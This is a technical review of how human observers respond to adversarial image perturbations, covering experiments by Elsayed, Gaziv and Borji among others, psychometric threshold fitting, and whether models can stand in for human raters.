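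An upright perturbation might cause mistakes only by covering important parts of the object. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran a version, with a slightly larger budget of 40/255, in which both answers were wrong. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". People chose the attack's target more than half the time, so the perturbation must have added something that suggested the target. But participants had to press one of the two answers, so someone could press "dog" while seeing only an odd-looking aeroplane.

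Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the test with cats and dogs and no time limit. Fifty people made mistakes on 13.5% of the upright pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones. So a small difference remained even without a time limit, though people still gave the original class about 86% of the time.

Elsayed and colleagues noted that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit would need a better source of correct labels than people. A study of label changes doesn't need one, because it takes the answer people give without a time limit as the label. By that standard, most of these perturbations of 32/255 did not change the label.

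### Small preferences without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested for an effect at the budgets robustness researchers normally use. They attacked six networks with L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and, with no time limit, picked the one that looked more like a given class.

| The two versions | Example of a question | How far answers leaned towards the attack |
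|---|---|---|
| One made more like its own class, one made less like it | Which of these cats is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| One pushed towards another class, one with a mirror image of the same perturbation | Which of these omelettes is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| Each pushed towards a different class | Which of these omelettes is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of answers that agreed with the attack, minus 50%. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each comparison. The share was higher at larger budgets, but it was already reliably above 50% at 2/255.

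The third comparison is the most convincing because a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures can't explain its result. Participants saw the same pair under two different questions, such as which version was more cat-like and which was more truck-like, and their choices changed with the question. In the first comparison, the attack might have made one cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might have picked whichever version looked more distorted, although a separate check didn't support this.

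People's preferences were still much weaker than a network's. At 2/255, people in the third comparison agreed with the attack 52% of the time, while a network that the attack hadn't used agreed 85.3% of the time.

A preference like this can exist without any change in the label. Suppose an omelette gives a viewer evidence of strength 10 for "omelette" and 0 for "cat", and a perturbation raises the evidence for "cat" to 0.2. Someone who names the picture compares 10 with 0.2 and says "omelette". Someone who has to pick the more cat-like of two omelettes compares 0.2 with 0, because both pictures are equally omelette-like. If each impression varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the perturbed version wins

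Φ(0.2 / √2) ≈ 56% of the time

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about the size of the preference in the experiment, and yet in this example the perturbation has covered only 2% of the distance to a new label.

The effect is small, and the p-values are small because people made so many judgments. In the third comparison, 389 people made 96 judgments each, or roughly 9,300 at each budget. With that many answers, chance alone would seldom move the average by more than one percentage point, so even a 2-point preference is statistically clear. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures directly, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

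Even if the label-change distance is large for most photographs, it could be very small for one that is already close to another class. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that already looks rather like a dog, and they judged that a perturbation of 8/255 made it look more like one, even on long viewing. They describe this picture as atypical and left it out of the experiment.

The type of network also affected how much of the target class people noticed. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of the picture from the start. At a perturbation size of 16/255, people chose the self-attention network's image as more like the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention network's perturbations followed the edges of objects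 more closely, and this difference correlated weakly with people's choices on individual pairs.

### The nine-animal experiment

Gaziv and colleagues changed the network differently, by using adversarial training. They compared a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with three robust versions trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The networks were otherwise identical, so any difference in how people responded should come from the training.

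The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, whose nine classes are all familiar animals: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, the researchers ran one untargeted attack and one attack towards each of the other eight classes. They did this at L2 budgets from 0.1 to 50, with enough steps for the attack to use the whole budget. The smallest budget had 200 steps of 0.02, and the largest had 2,000 steps of 2.

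They recruited 119 people through Mechanical Turk. In each trial:

1. The participant pressed a button in the middle of the screen, which drew their gaze there.
2. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200.
3. Nine buttons appeared in a circle, one per animal, in a new random order each time.
4. The participant chose the best description, with no time limit.

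Each session had 130 trials, 100 of them with pictures from the main experiment. Another 20 showed unaltered photographs. The remaining 10 showed a blue circle or triangle, with both shapes included among the nine buttons, to check how often a participant wasn't paying attention.

Gaziv and colleagues used the shape trials to correct for random answers. Suppose a participant stops paying attention in a share γ of trials and then presses any of the nine buttons with equal probability. If the participant would choose some answer with probability p when paying attention, the experiment will measure

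p̂ = p(1 − γ) + γ/9

An attentive person should get every shape right, so someone who gets a share c of them right has

γ = (1 − c) / (1 − 1/9)

Solving the first equation for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

For example, someone who gets nine shapes out of ten right has a γ of about 0.11. If this person chose the attack's target in 55% of trials, the corrected rate is 61%. Most participants needed no correction. The mean γ was 4.9%. At that value, a measured rate of about 58% becomes 60%, so the main results don't depend on the correction.

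### How people's answers changed

At a budget of 30, untargeted attacks on the model trained at a budget of 3 moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original class. Attacks on the standard model had almost no effect on people, although they made the network misclassify images at far smaller budgets. Attacks on the models trained at 1 and 10 were less effective than attacks on the model trained at 3.

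With targeted attacks at the same budget, people chose the attack's target about 60% of the time for both the model trained at 3 and the model trained at 10. Targeted attacks on the standard model again had no effect on which animal people chose.

Gaziv and colleagues also blended each photograph with a random photograph of the target animal, up to the same budget. This had no effect at budgets up to 30 either. A budget of 30 covers only about 23% of the distance between two typical ImageNet photographs, so the blend still looks mostly like the original photograph, with the target animal faintly visible over it.

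They then ranked all the methods by the smallest budget that noticeably affected people's choice of target. The model trained at 3 came first, followed by the model trained at 10, blending, and the model trained at 1. The standard model never had a noticeable effect.

Gaziv and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to these perturbations than a network was, needing about twice as large a perturbation to reach the same rate of changed answers. The network in this comparison was a second copy of the one they had attacked, trained from a different random starting point and shown the same pictures. Using the attacked network itself would have been unfair, because the attack had access to its gradients and had no such access to people.

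This gap might be narrower with a better model. The attack searched for directions in which a ResNet-50 is sensitive, and the second network was also a ResNet-50. If people are most sensitive in slightly different directions, attacking a model that matched human vision more closely could produce smaller perturbations that change the label people choose. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as lower bounds on how often a small perturbation can move a photograph into another class.

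### Lost recognition and the missing "none" button

The figure of 90% is less informative than it looks, because participants had no "none of these" button. If the attack had made every picture unrecognisable and everyone had guessed, one guess in nine would have matched the original animal by chance, and the other 89% would have missed it. The result for untargeted attacks is therefore almost exactly what we would expect if people simply couldn't recognise the animals.

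Someone can look carefully at a ruined photograph and still have to guess. The correction for random answers can't remove such guesses, because it only estimates how often people fail to pay attention to a plain blue circle.

Most of the pictures were probably still recognisable as some animal, because people chose the target 60% of the time in the targeted attacks. If they had only been guessing, they would have chosen it 11% of the time. If they had still recognised the original animal, they would have chosen the target about 1.5% of the time, since they misclassified 11.6% of unaltered photographs, an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong animals.

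A rough calculation shows how many of these answers could be lucky guesses. Let s be the share of trials in which people really saw the target, and suppose they guessed evenly among the nine animals in all the others. Then

s + (1 − s)/9 = 0.6

which gives s = 0.55. If people recognised the original animal in some of the other trials, there were fewer lucky guesses and s is closer to 0.6. Under this assumption, then, between 55% and 60% of the answers reflect a new class.

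People don't guess evenly among the answers they are offered. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) examined an earlier claim that people can work out which labels networks give to strange adversarial images. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between people and images. The agreement that remained seemed to come from educated guesses, in which people matched a superficial feature such as colour to one of the few answers on offer. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

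The same thing could have raised the 60%. A participant who sees a greenish blur and nine buttons might well press "frog", and the blur may be green because the attack targeted the frog class. That participant would probably not have said "frog" if asked to describe the picture freely. Nobody knows how many answers were like this, but offering a "none of these" button or asking for a free description would help to measure it.

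The 60% is also an average over many pictures and targets, so we can't tell from it how many pictures changed class. People might have chosen the target every time for 60% of the pictures and never for the rest, or 60% of the time for every picture. Under the rule that Tramèr and colleagues used for digits, where 70% of people must agree on the new class, 60% of the attacks would have succeeded in the first case and none in the second. Gaziv and colleagues only required answers from at least two people per picture, which is too few to apply such a rule.

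On the other hand, a label-change distance requires only one successful target. Each photograph had eight targets, and some were presumably easier to reach than others. If people see even one of the eight as a new animal, the photograph's label-change distance is at most 30. The share of photographs with a distance of at most 30 could therefore be well above 60%, the average over all targets.

### Random noise of the same length

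Participants also classified photographs with random noise added. According to the supplement to the published version of the study, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the researchers drew a random number for every pixel value, rescaled these numbers to the chosen L2 length and clipped any pixel that left the valid range. People misclassified 13.4% of pictures with noise of L2 length up to 30, compared with 11.6% of unaltered ones.

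The standard errors are 3.0 and 2.6 points, so noise might have raised the error rate by several points or not at all. Either way, the untargeted attack had a far larger effect.

This is partly because noise averages out. At an L2 of 30, or about 20/255 per value, the random ups and downs in a patch ten pixels square largely cancel. The patch's average colour changes by only about 2/255, and the noise looks like grain. An attack that raises all hundred pixels together brightens the patch by the full 20/255, and a hundred such patches can form a stripe or the outline of an ear.

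Gaziv and colleagues tested the common assumption among researchers that people's labels are stable under any perturbation this small. They found short routes from one class to another, which they call "wormholes".

The distance of 30 is short compared with the 130 between typical photographs, but it is ten times the L2 budget used to train the best guide model. It is also longer than the goldfinch and hermit crab edits of Tramèr and colleagues. Their photographs were easier to change with a short edit because the object was small, while Gaziv and colleagues attacked randomly chosen photographs.

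### Other starting pictures

The targeted attack also worked on pictures from outside the dataset. All of these tests used the model trained at 3, with a perturbation budget of 30.

| Starting picture | Answers that named the target |
|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| The same nine animals from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
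| Random noise | 70% |

The experiment in the second row is the best check on the main result because it also tests whether people switch from seeing one of the nine animals to seeing another. The success rate fell by nine points but remained far above chance.

Results for the arbitrary photographs are harder to interpret because the photographs needn't show an animal, and when they didn't, none of the buttons gave the original class. Someone who sees a chair with faint whiskers can only choose the closest animal, like the participants who saw an aeroplane and had to choose between "cat" and "dog".

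Starting from random noise gave the highest rate, even though Gaziv and colleagues thought the resulting pictures often looked unconvincing for some targets. The noise contained no original object to compete with the new one, so even a crude hint may have been enough for people to choose among nine animals. This fits the concern about educated guesses. It also suggests that a large part of the perturbation in a normal photograph has to suppress the old class.

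The researchers also tried nine new targets, including koalas, owls, octopuses and zebras. The model had no output for these groups, so the researchers averaged its internal features over 60 photographs of each animal and aimed the attack at that average. People chose the targets less often than in the main experiment, but still much more often than the alternatives. Another test aimed the attack at two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird. People's answers were often split between the two, and the attack usually mixed the animals' features together instead of placing one animal beside the other.

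### Longer viewing

Elsayed and colleagues found their main effect in photographs that people saw for a fifteenth of a second, so the results with the 200-millisecond display might also depend on how briefly people saw the images. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the untargeted test with displays of up to 800 milliseconds, at a budget of 20 instead of 30. The share of changed answers stayed about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds and was at most modestly higher at 17 milliseconds.

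So these perturbations don't depend on people having too little time to look properly. This is an important difference from the earlier experiments, and one would expect it if the picture really does contain parts of another animal. But 800 milliseconds is still short, and people labelling a dataset can study a picture for as long as they want. Some might then recognise an altered dog as a dog, or decide that the picture shows nothing in particular, but this experiment gave people no chance to do either.

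### Using the same method to make pictures clearer

If a robust model can find changes that weaken a class, it should also find changes that strengthen it. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues tested this in *L-WISE* (2024) by reversing the attack to raise the model's score for the original class within an L2 budget. Gaziv and DiCarlo helped with the study, so it isn't an independent replication.

In the first experiment, 62 people saw photographs for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They named 75% of the originals correctly, and 84% of those perturbed by up to 20. Accuracy improved more on difficult photographs than on easy ones. Three ordinary image enhancement methods, which adjust things like contrast and lighting, made no significant difference to accuracy, though they changed the pictures more on average (by 26, 43 and 106).

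A perturbation of 20 can therefore make a photograph easier to recognise as its original class, while an untargeted attack with the same budget makes people stop choosing that class. If a robust model mislabelled the clearer picture, that would be an ordinary mistake, but a tester who excluded every perturbation of this size because some change the label people give would miss it.

Talbot and colleagues then used the method for teaching. Beginners learned to tell apart four species of moth from pictures that exaggerated the differences. The budget started at 8 and was halved after each block of trials until the pictures were unaltered. The program also chose easy pictures first. On a final test with ordinary photographs, these learners got 60% right, compared with 47% for people who had trained on unaltered pictures in random order. For photographs of skin lesions, also in four classes, the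 scores were 47% and 38%. Most of the gain remained when the researchers kept the perturbations but chose the pictures at random.

These results answer part of the criticism about forced choices. The moths had made-up names, so learners couldn't match a vague patch of colour to a familiar word. Learning from the altered pictures also helped them with unaltered ones, so the model must have emphasised features that real members of the class share. In one species, for example, it enlarged the characteristic spots on the wings.

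One weakness of the method is that harmless moles all began to look like the same smooth blob at large budgets. When the goal is to change the label, an attack on a robust model may likewise exaggerate the target class and change the image more than people would need to see that class.

### Other networks and other tests

Gaziv and colleagues' main results all come from one architecture. Talbot and colleagues also predicted how difficult pictures were, and made them clearer, with XCiT, a type of self-attention network. That is encouraging, but they strengthened the original class and didn't measure how much a picture must change to reach a new class.

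A comparison of networks gives one reason to expect similar results from other robust models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) looked for the directions of pixel change to which each model responded most strongly. These directions overlapped somewhat between robust models but hardly at all between standard ones, so an attack on one robust model should often affect another. Whether it also affects people has to be tested on people.

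*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* tested people on images at the boundaries between classes. The researchers generated digits that two networks classified differently or that were ambiguous to one network, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits. A similar test with ImageNet classes gave consistent results. But the researchers used a generative model to keep the images natural, because images generated with only a classifier as a guide are often hard to recognise. The images were not altered versions of originals, so the experiment does not measure how far an image must change before people change its label.

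A network can be poor at predicting where people will disagree. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and the spread of people's answers was 0.08, and it rose to 0.74 after the network was trained on people's answers. Further training on one person's answers made the networks about five percentage points better at predicting that person, so some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between individuals. Two people may therefore need slightly different amounts of perturbation before they change their label for the same image.

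Reznik and colleagues give the strongest reason not to use a robust model in place of human judges. Even on pictures that all ten participants put in the same class, their four models (two convolutional and two self-attention networks) matched the participants' answers only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The models did no better when participants said they were certain.

Choosing pictures that were hard for everyone doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When simulated people followed one model's predictions, with a realistic amount of human inconsistency, that model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of their answers. No model matched real people's answers nearly that often. Among 17 other robust models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often, so the top model on a leaderboard isn't necessarily the best guide for changing human labels.

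These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, because a robust model's gradient can point towards changes that affect people even if the model's class boundary differs from people's.

The two studies also used different kinds of robust model. Reznik and colleagues tested models trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255, while Gaziv and colleagues relied mainly on L2 training. Gaziv and colleagues also tried L∞ attacks and judged by eye that the changes in class were about as strong as with L2 attacks of comparable size. But models trained with L∞ budgets produced much weaker changes.

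## Turning people's answers into a threshold

Gaziv and colleagues chose a perturbation size and measured how many answers changed. To find a threshold, an experimenter instead chooses a share of changed answers and looks for the perturbation size that produces it. The experimenter has to collect answers at several sizes, fit a curve to them, and set a rule for which point on the curve counts as a change of label.

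### The psychometric function

Psychologists call such a curve a psychometric function. It gives the probability of a certain answer at each strength of a stimulus, which here is the perturbation size ε. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, describe the usual form. Adapted to the share of people who still name the original class, it is

A(ε) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · (1 − F(ε))

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the perturbation grows. A common choice is the logistic curve:

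F(ε) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ε − m)))

The two formulas have four parameters:

- The midpoint m is the size at which F reaches one half.
- The slope k sets how quickly F rises. With m = 10 and k = 0.5, F goes from 10% at a size of 5.6 to 90% at 14.4.
- The guessing rate γ is how often people who recognise nothing still pick the original class by luck. It depends on the task, and with ten buttons and no way to decline it is about 10%.
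- The lapse rate λ is how often people get even an easy picture wrong, for example because they blinked.

The curve therefore starts near 1 − λ for clean pictures and levels off at γ. If the curve instead shows the share of people who name an attack's target, it rises, because F(ε) replaces 1 − F(ε).

The rate at which people choose the original class can fall below γ if they see a new class, because they then have no reason to guess. This happened with Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits.

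As *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains, lapses squeeze the curve vertically and leave its shape otherwise unchanged. An experimenter can undo this, and remove lucky guesses too, by solving the first formula for the share of people who really still recognise the original class:

1 − F(ε) = (A(ε) − γ) / (1 − γ − λ)

Suppose people choose among ten buttons and name 95% of clean pictures correctly. If 52.5% of answers are correct at some perturbation size, the corrected share is (0.525 − 0.1) / 0.85 = 0.5, which makes that size the midpoint. Gaziv and colleagues make a similar correction for each participant, using trials with plain shapes.

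Ignoring lapses can badly distort the fitted curve. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who chooses between two answers at six signal strengths, about 50 times at each, and makes no mistakes at the strongest. Changing one of those correct answers at the strongest signal to a wrong one cut the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. The fit assumed a lapse rate of zero, which made an error on such an easy trial almost impossible unless the whole curve was flatter. When the fit allowed a lapse rate between 0 and 6%, the slope was 1.062.

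Wichmann and Hill concluded that letting the lapse rate vary removes nearly all the bias. Prins tried to reproduce this result in 2012 but still found systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes. The makers of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves, warn that data with few trials near the flat end of the curve contain almost no information about lapses. In a perturbation study, the clean pictures are at that end, so every participant should label some of them.

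Some mistakes on clean pictures may not be lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that people can also get the easiest items wrong because they can't perceive them well enough. This could plausibly happen with CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. Some photographs will be harder than others, so using one lapse rate for the whole dataset may overcorrect for some and undercorrect for others.

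### Choosing a criterion

Suppose an attack pushes a photograph of a dog towards "cat", and a new group of people labels the result at each size. The answers below are invented:

| L2 size | "Dog" | "Cat" | "None of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| 15 | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| 20 | 6% | 76% | 18% |

If we draw straight lines between these points, "dog" falls to half its clean rate at a size of 9.7. "Cat" overtakes "dog" at 11.3, and reaches a majority at 13.6 and 70% at 18.5. The same answers can therefore give thresholds that differ by a factor of almost two.

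A common rule sets the threshold at the perturbation size where accuracy falls to half its value on clean images. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models (2020)*, for example, finds this point on a fitted logistic curve to compare programs that recognise the same person in different photographs. But if people are labelling a picture of a dog, the rule only measures when they stop seeing the dog. The result would be the same if everyone who stopped saying "dog" pressed "none of these", so the rule can't establish the distance at which people change the label to another class.

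The rule also works badly when people have to guess. With two buttons and a clean accuracy of 95%, half of clean accuracy is 47.5%, which is below the 50% that guessing produces. Even if people could no longer recognise the pictures at all, their accuracy would stay near 50% and the experiment would yield no threshold.

Requiring a majority for one other class comes closer to the definition of ε∗. Tramèr and colleagues' 70% rule is stricter, so it gives larger thresholds but leaves fewer doubtful cases. Both rules need enough raters. If 60% of people would call a picture a cat, it should fail the 70% rule, but with five raters it will pass about 34% of the time, because at least four will happen to call it a cat. The chance of passing falls to 25% with 20 raters and about 10% with 50.

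This matters more when an experimenter tries several attacks and keeps the best. Suppose eight attacks on one photograph each produce a picture that 60% of people would assign to the target class. With five raters per picture, at least one of the eight will pass the 70% rule about 96% of the time. Showing the chosen picture to new raters would remove this bias.

### One curve per picture or one for all

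Few experiments collect enough answers to fit a curve to each picture, so researchers usually pool answers across many pictures. Two more invented pictures show how pooling can mislead. Each percentage is the share of people who still name the original class.

| L2 size | Picture A | Picture B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
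| 12 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 15 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Picture A has a threshold of 3 and picture B has one of 15. The rate pooled across both pictures is 50% from 6 to 12, so an analyst might report a threshold of 9, which is wrong for both. A tester who then chose a cautious budget of 6 would still allow perturbations that make everyone stop seeing A's original class.

The flat stretch in the pooled curve reveals the problem when there are only two pictures, but the thresholds of hundreds of pictures can blend into an ordinary-looking S-curve. Its gentle slope might suggest that people hesitate over every picture, when they could be certain about each one and change their label at a different perturbation size for each.

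Fitting a separate threshold for each picture takes many answers. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated observers who each gave 60 to 120 answers for a single threshold. Testing at fixed levels was the least precise method, with the middle half of its estimates spanning more than 50% of the true value. The best adaptive methods, which choose each new level based on earlier answers, reduced this range to about 15% with 120 answers.

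An adaptive method would need some changes to work for labelled pictures. Each new perturbation size has to be shown to a new person to avoid priming.

A mixed model is a compromise between fitting a separate curve to each picture and fitting one curve to all of them. It gives picture i its own midpoint, m + uᵢ, and assumes that the differences uᵢ follow a normal distribution, whose spread it estimates from all the answers. *The length of a piece of string*, a 2026 study of how people judge the length of lines, used such a model to allow for differences between observers, and *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* covers a Bayesian version. The estimated spread would show how much thresholds vary between pictures. But when a picture has few answers, the model pulls its midpoint towards the average, so it can still overestimate the thresholds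 of the most fragile pictures.

### A worked example with very large perturbations

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, provides human answers at enough sizes to draw a curve. The perturbations are unusual, though. Instead of a small change that alters the model's label, the attack makes a large one that keeps it, in the hope that people will no longer recognise the picture:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

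Here ε is a minimum distance, f is the model and y is the original label. At each step, the attack changes the picture to make the model more confident in y. If the new picture is less than ε from the original, the attack moves it back out to distance ε.

Borji (2022) proposed the idea in an earlier paper with the same main title and drew hypothetical curves for people and models, but didn't test anyone. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar attack to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four standard networks. At a perturbation setting of 80 out of 255, the attacked network kept its label for 43.5% to 94.4% of the pictures, depending on the network and the version of the attack. Other networks kept it less than 4% of the time. Nie and colleagues wrote that people could hardly classify the pictures, but they didn't test anyone either.

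In Borji's 2026 pilot study, five participants labelled CIFAR-10 pictures with no time limit, choosing one of ten classes or "cannot tell". Nobody saw the same photograph at two perturbation sizes, and everyone labelled the clean pictures as an attention check. For comparison, some pictures had random noise of the same L2 norm instead of an attack.

| Minimum L2 distance | Correct | 95% interval | "Cannot tell" | Answers | Correct with random noise |
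|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85% | 72–95% | 7% | 40 | 85% |
| 1 | 88% | 69–100% | 6% | 16 | 73% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 71–100% | 0% | 17 | 81% |
| 5 | 63% | 42–84% | 11% | 19 | 50% |
| 8 | 37% | 16–58% | 37% | 19 | 44% |
| 12 | 9% | 0–22% | 78% | 23 | 8% |
| 16 | 8% | 0–25% | 83% | 12 | 5% |

The last column counts only original-class answers, like the second. Half of clean accuracy is 42.5%, which the attacked pictures cross between 5 and 8. Straight-line interpolation gives

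5 + 3 × (0.63 − 0.425) / (0.63 − 0.37) ≈ 7.4

The same calculation for random noise gives 8.2. Even the smaller figure, an L2 of 7.4, is about 15 times RobustBench's CIFAR-10 budget and averages a change of 34/255 per value.

There are far too few answers to conclude that the attack confuses people at a slightly smaller distance than noise does. At a distance of 8, a single answer changes the result by five percentage points. Interpolating along the lower ends of the intervals puts the threshold for attacked pictures at about 5.0, and the upper ends put it at about 9.7. This range isn't a proper confidence interval, but it is much wider than the gap between the estimated thresholds of 7.4 for attacked pictures and 8.2 for noise.

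Which perturbation has the lower threshold also depends on the criterion. If we define the threshold as the size at which accuracy falls to 60%, it is about 5.3 for the attack and 4.2 for noise, so noise now seems to confuse people at a smaller size.

#### Why this isn't a label-change distance

At the largest distance, people pressed "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Subtracting the "cannot tell" and correct answers from 100% leaves the share that named a wrong class: about 8% for clean pictures, 26% at distances of 5 and 8, 13% at 12 and 8% at 16. These answers never came close to a majority, even with all the wrong classes combined. The threshold of 7.4 therefore measures when people stop recognizing the original class, and the experiment found no distance at which most people chose a new one.

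Answers naming another class also rose and then fell, though there were so few of them that this could be chance. The same could happen in a targeted attack if the target first becomes visible and then disappears as the picture breaks up. An ordinary psychometric function can't describe this pattern. When Chopin and colleagues simulated observers whose performance rose and then fell, every method that assumed a steady rise overestimated the threshold, with a median error above 4,000%. Using 120 answers instead of 60 barely reduced the error.

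#### What the model did

The attacked model, a standard ResNet-18, kept its label on every picture in the study. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 did the same when Borji attacked it in the same way. Its robust accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack was 45%, compared with 0% for the standard model, but this robustness did not protect it from Borji's attack. This isn't surprising, since adversarial training never penalises a model for keeping its label under large perturbations.

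But the participants saw only pictures made with the standard model. People might still see the original class in some of the robust model's pictures, since Talbot and colleagues used a similar method to make photographs easier to recognise. For those pictures, keeping the label would be correct. We would need people's answers to the robust model's pictures to know how many it got wrong.

### Whether a model can replace the human raters

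Paying people to label every picture at every perturbation size is expensive, so Borji also tried using models in their place. These included VGG-11, a network the attack hadn't used, and CLIP, which chose the class name that best matched each picture.

| Rater | Attack, distance 8 | Attack, distance 16 | Noise, distance 8 | Noise, distance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37% | 8% | 44% | 5% |
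| VGG-11 | 64% | 48.5% | 15% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 66% | 24% | 17% | not given |

VGG-11 recognised attacked pictures much more often than people did, and at a distance of 8 it recognised noisy ones much less often. If the threshold is the distance at which accuracy falls to half its value on clean pictures, VGG-11's threshold is above 16 for the attack and about 3.1 for noise, compared with 7.4 and 8.2 for people. No single correction factor could convert both of VGG-11's thresholds into people's. The attack probably leaves VGG-11 too many clues because it strengthens features that similar networks share.

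At the largest distance, CLIP's score of 24% is closer to the human score of 8% than it looks. CLIP had to choose one of ten classes, while people could decline to answer. Correcting for guessing lowers CLIP's score to about 16%, and the human score is one correct answer out of twelve.

#### Which models predict people best

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compared how well nine MNIST models and seven CIFAR-10 models predicted human judgments. It used synthetic images, made from random noise, that each had two models confidently assigning different classes.

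Thirty people rated 820 pictures of digits, and 60 people rated CIFAR-10 pictures. For each class, they rated how likely the picture was to contain it, from 0 to 100%, and they could give every class zero. This makes the test more useful for perturbed pictures than a forced choice, because a model gets no credit for naming a digit that nobody can see.

The generative model ABS best predicted people's ratings for digits. For CIFAR-10, the best predictor was JEM-20, a network trained both to classify pictures and to estimate how plausible they are. Adversarially trained models came second on CIFAR-10, and were statistically indistinguishable from JEM-20 on the synthetic pictures alone. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings.

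A model's score on ordinary test pictures was a poor guide to how well it predicted people's ratings overall. ABS was the best of the nine models overall, although it predicted people's ratings of real MNIST digits less well than ordinary networks did. It still wasn't reliable, since it had low agreement with people on Tramèr and colleagues' invariance examples.

A model used in place of people can also put the threshold too high if it still recognises a dog, for example, after people no longer can. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, distorted photographs in six unusual ways, for instance by rebuilding them from tiny pictures of other things. They collected 11,400 answers from 19 people and tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best people.

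Even equal accuracy doesn't mean that a model and a person fail on the same pictures. Li and colleagues therefore also measured error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of pictures that both raters get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time will match in this way on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures even if their errors are unrelated, and κ is then zero. A study of individual thresholds needs a high κ, because it depends on which pictures fail and not just how many.

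#### Vision-language models as raters

Researchers have used GPT-4 to rate attacked CIFAR-10 images, and newer vision-language models can follow the same written instructions as people. Tests from 2026 suggest that how well these models do depends heavily on the question they are asked.

*DifFRACT (2026)* used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to judge pictures from an image generator whose internal features the researchers had altered. In four of the five experiments with three human raters, the model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. But on whether a reflection had disappeared, the model's answer was yes for 16 of 85 pictures, while the human rater's was yes for 44. The human answers would have passed a threshold of half the pictures, and the model's would have fallen far short.

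In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked six models to compare pairs of pictures for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference. None matched people on all three. The most self-consistent model wasn't always the one that agreed best with people, so consistent answers don't prove accuracy. Models generally agreed better with people when the pictures differed more. If the same holds for class labels, models will be least reliable for pictures near a threshold, where the evidence for two classes is almost equal.

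*Would you still call this Dax? (2026)* comes closer to asking about labels. It gives an object a made-up name, shows an altered version, and asks for a rating from 1 to 7 of whether both could have that name. The human study had 30 participants and 800 image pairs across eight levels of alteration, and the models answered a very similar question. However, the original stays in view throughout, and participants who decide that the name no longer fits the altered object don't say what they would call it instead.

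Anyone who wants to use a model as a rater should first collect human answers to some of the same perturbations, at several sizes, and compare the model's threshold with the human one. Agreement on clean pictures is too easy a test, and agreement on one kind of perturbation may not extend to another, as happened with VGG-11.

### Errors that make a threshold too large or too small

Borji's data can also show how much some common mistakes would change the threshold. The table starts from the threshold of 7.4 for attacked pictures and shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time. The result without the "cannot tell" button is based on the assumption that people would have guessed evenly among the ten classes instead.

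| Mistake | Effect on the threshold | Size of the effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean baseline, so the criterion is 50% correct | Too small | 6.5 instead of 7.4 |
| No "none" option, when measuring loss of the original class | Too large | 7.7 instead of 7.4 |
| No "none" option, when measuring a move to other classes | Too small | An apparent majority at 6.8, where there was really none at any size |
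| Too few budgets | Either | 8.8 with only 0 and 16, or 7.1 with only 0 and 8 |
| One attack direction treated as the minimum | Too large | Unknown |

Without a "none" option, people who don't recognize any class have to guess. One guess in ten lands on the original class, which makes that class seem recognizable under slightly larger perturbations than it is. The other nine wrongly suggest that people see a new class, which is a much more serious error when measuring ε∗.

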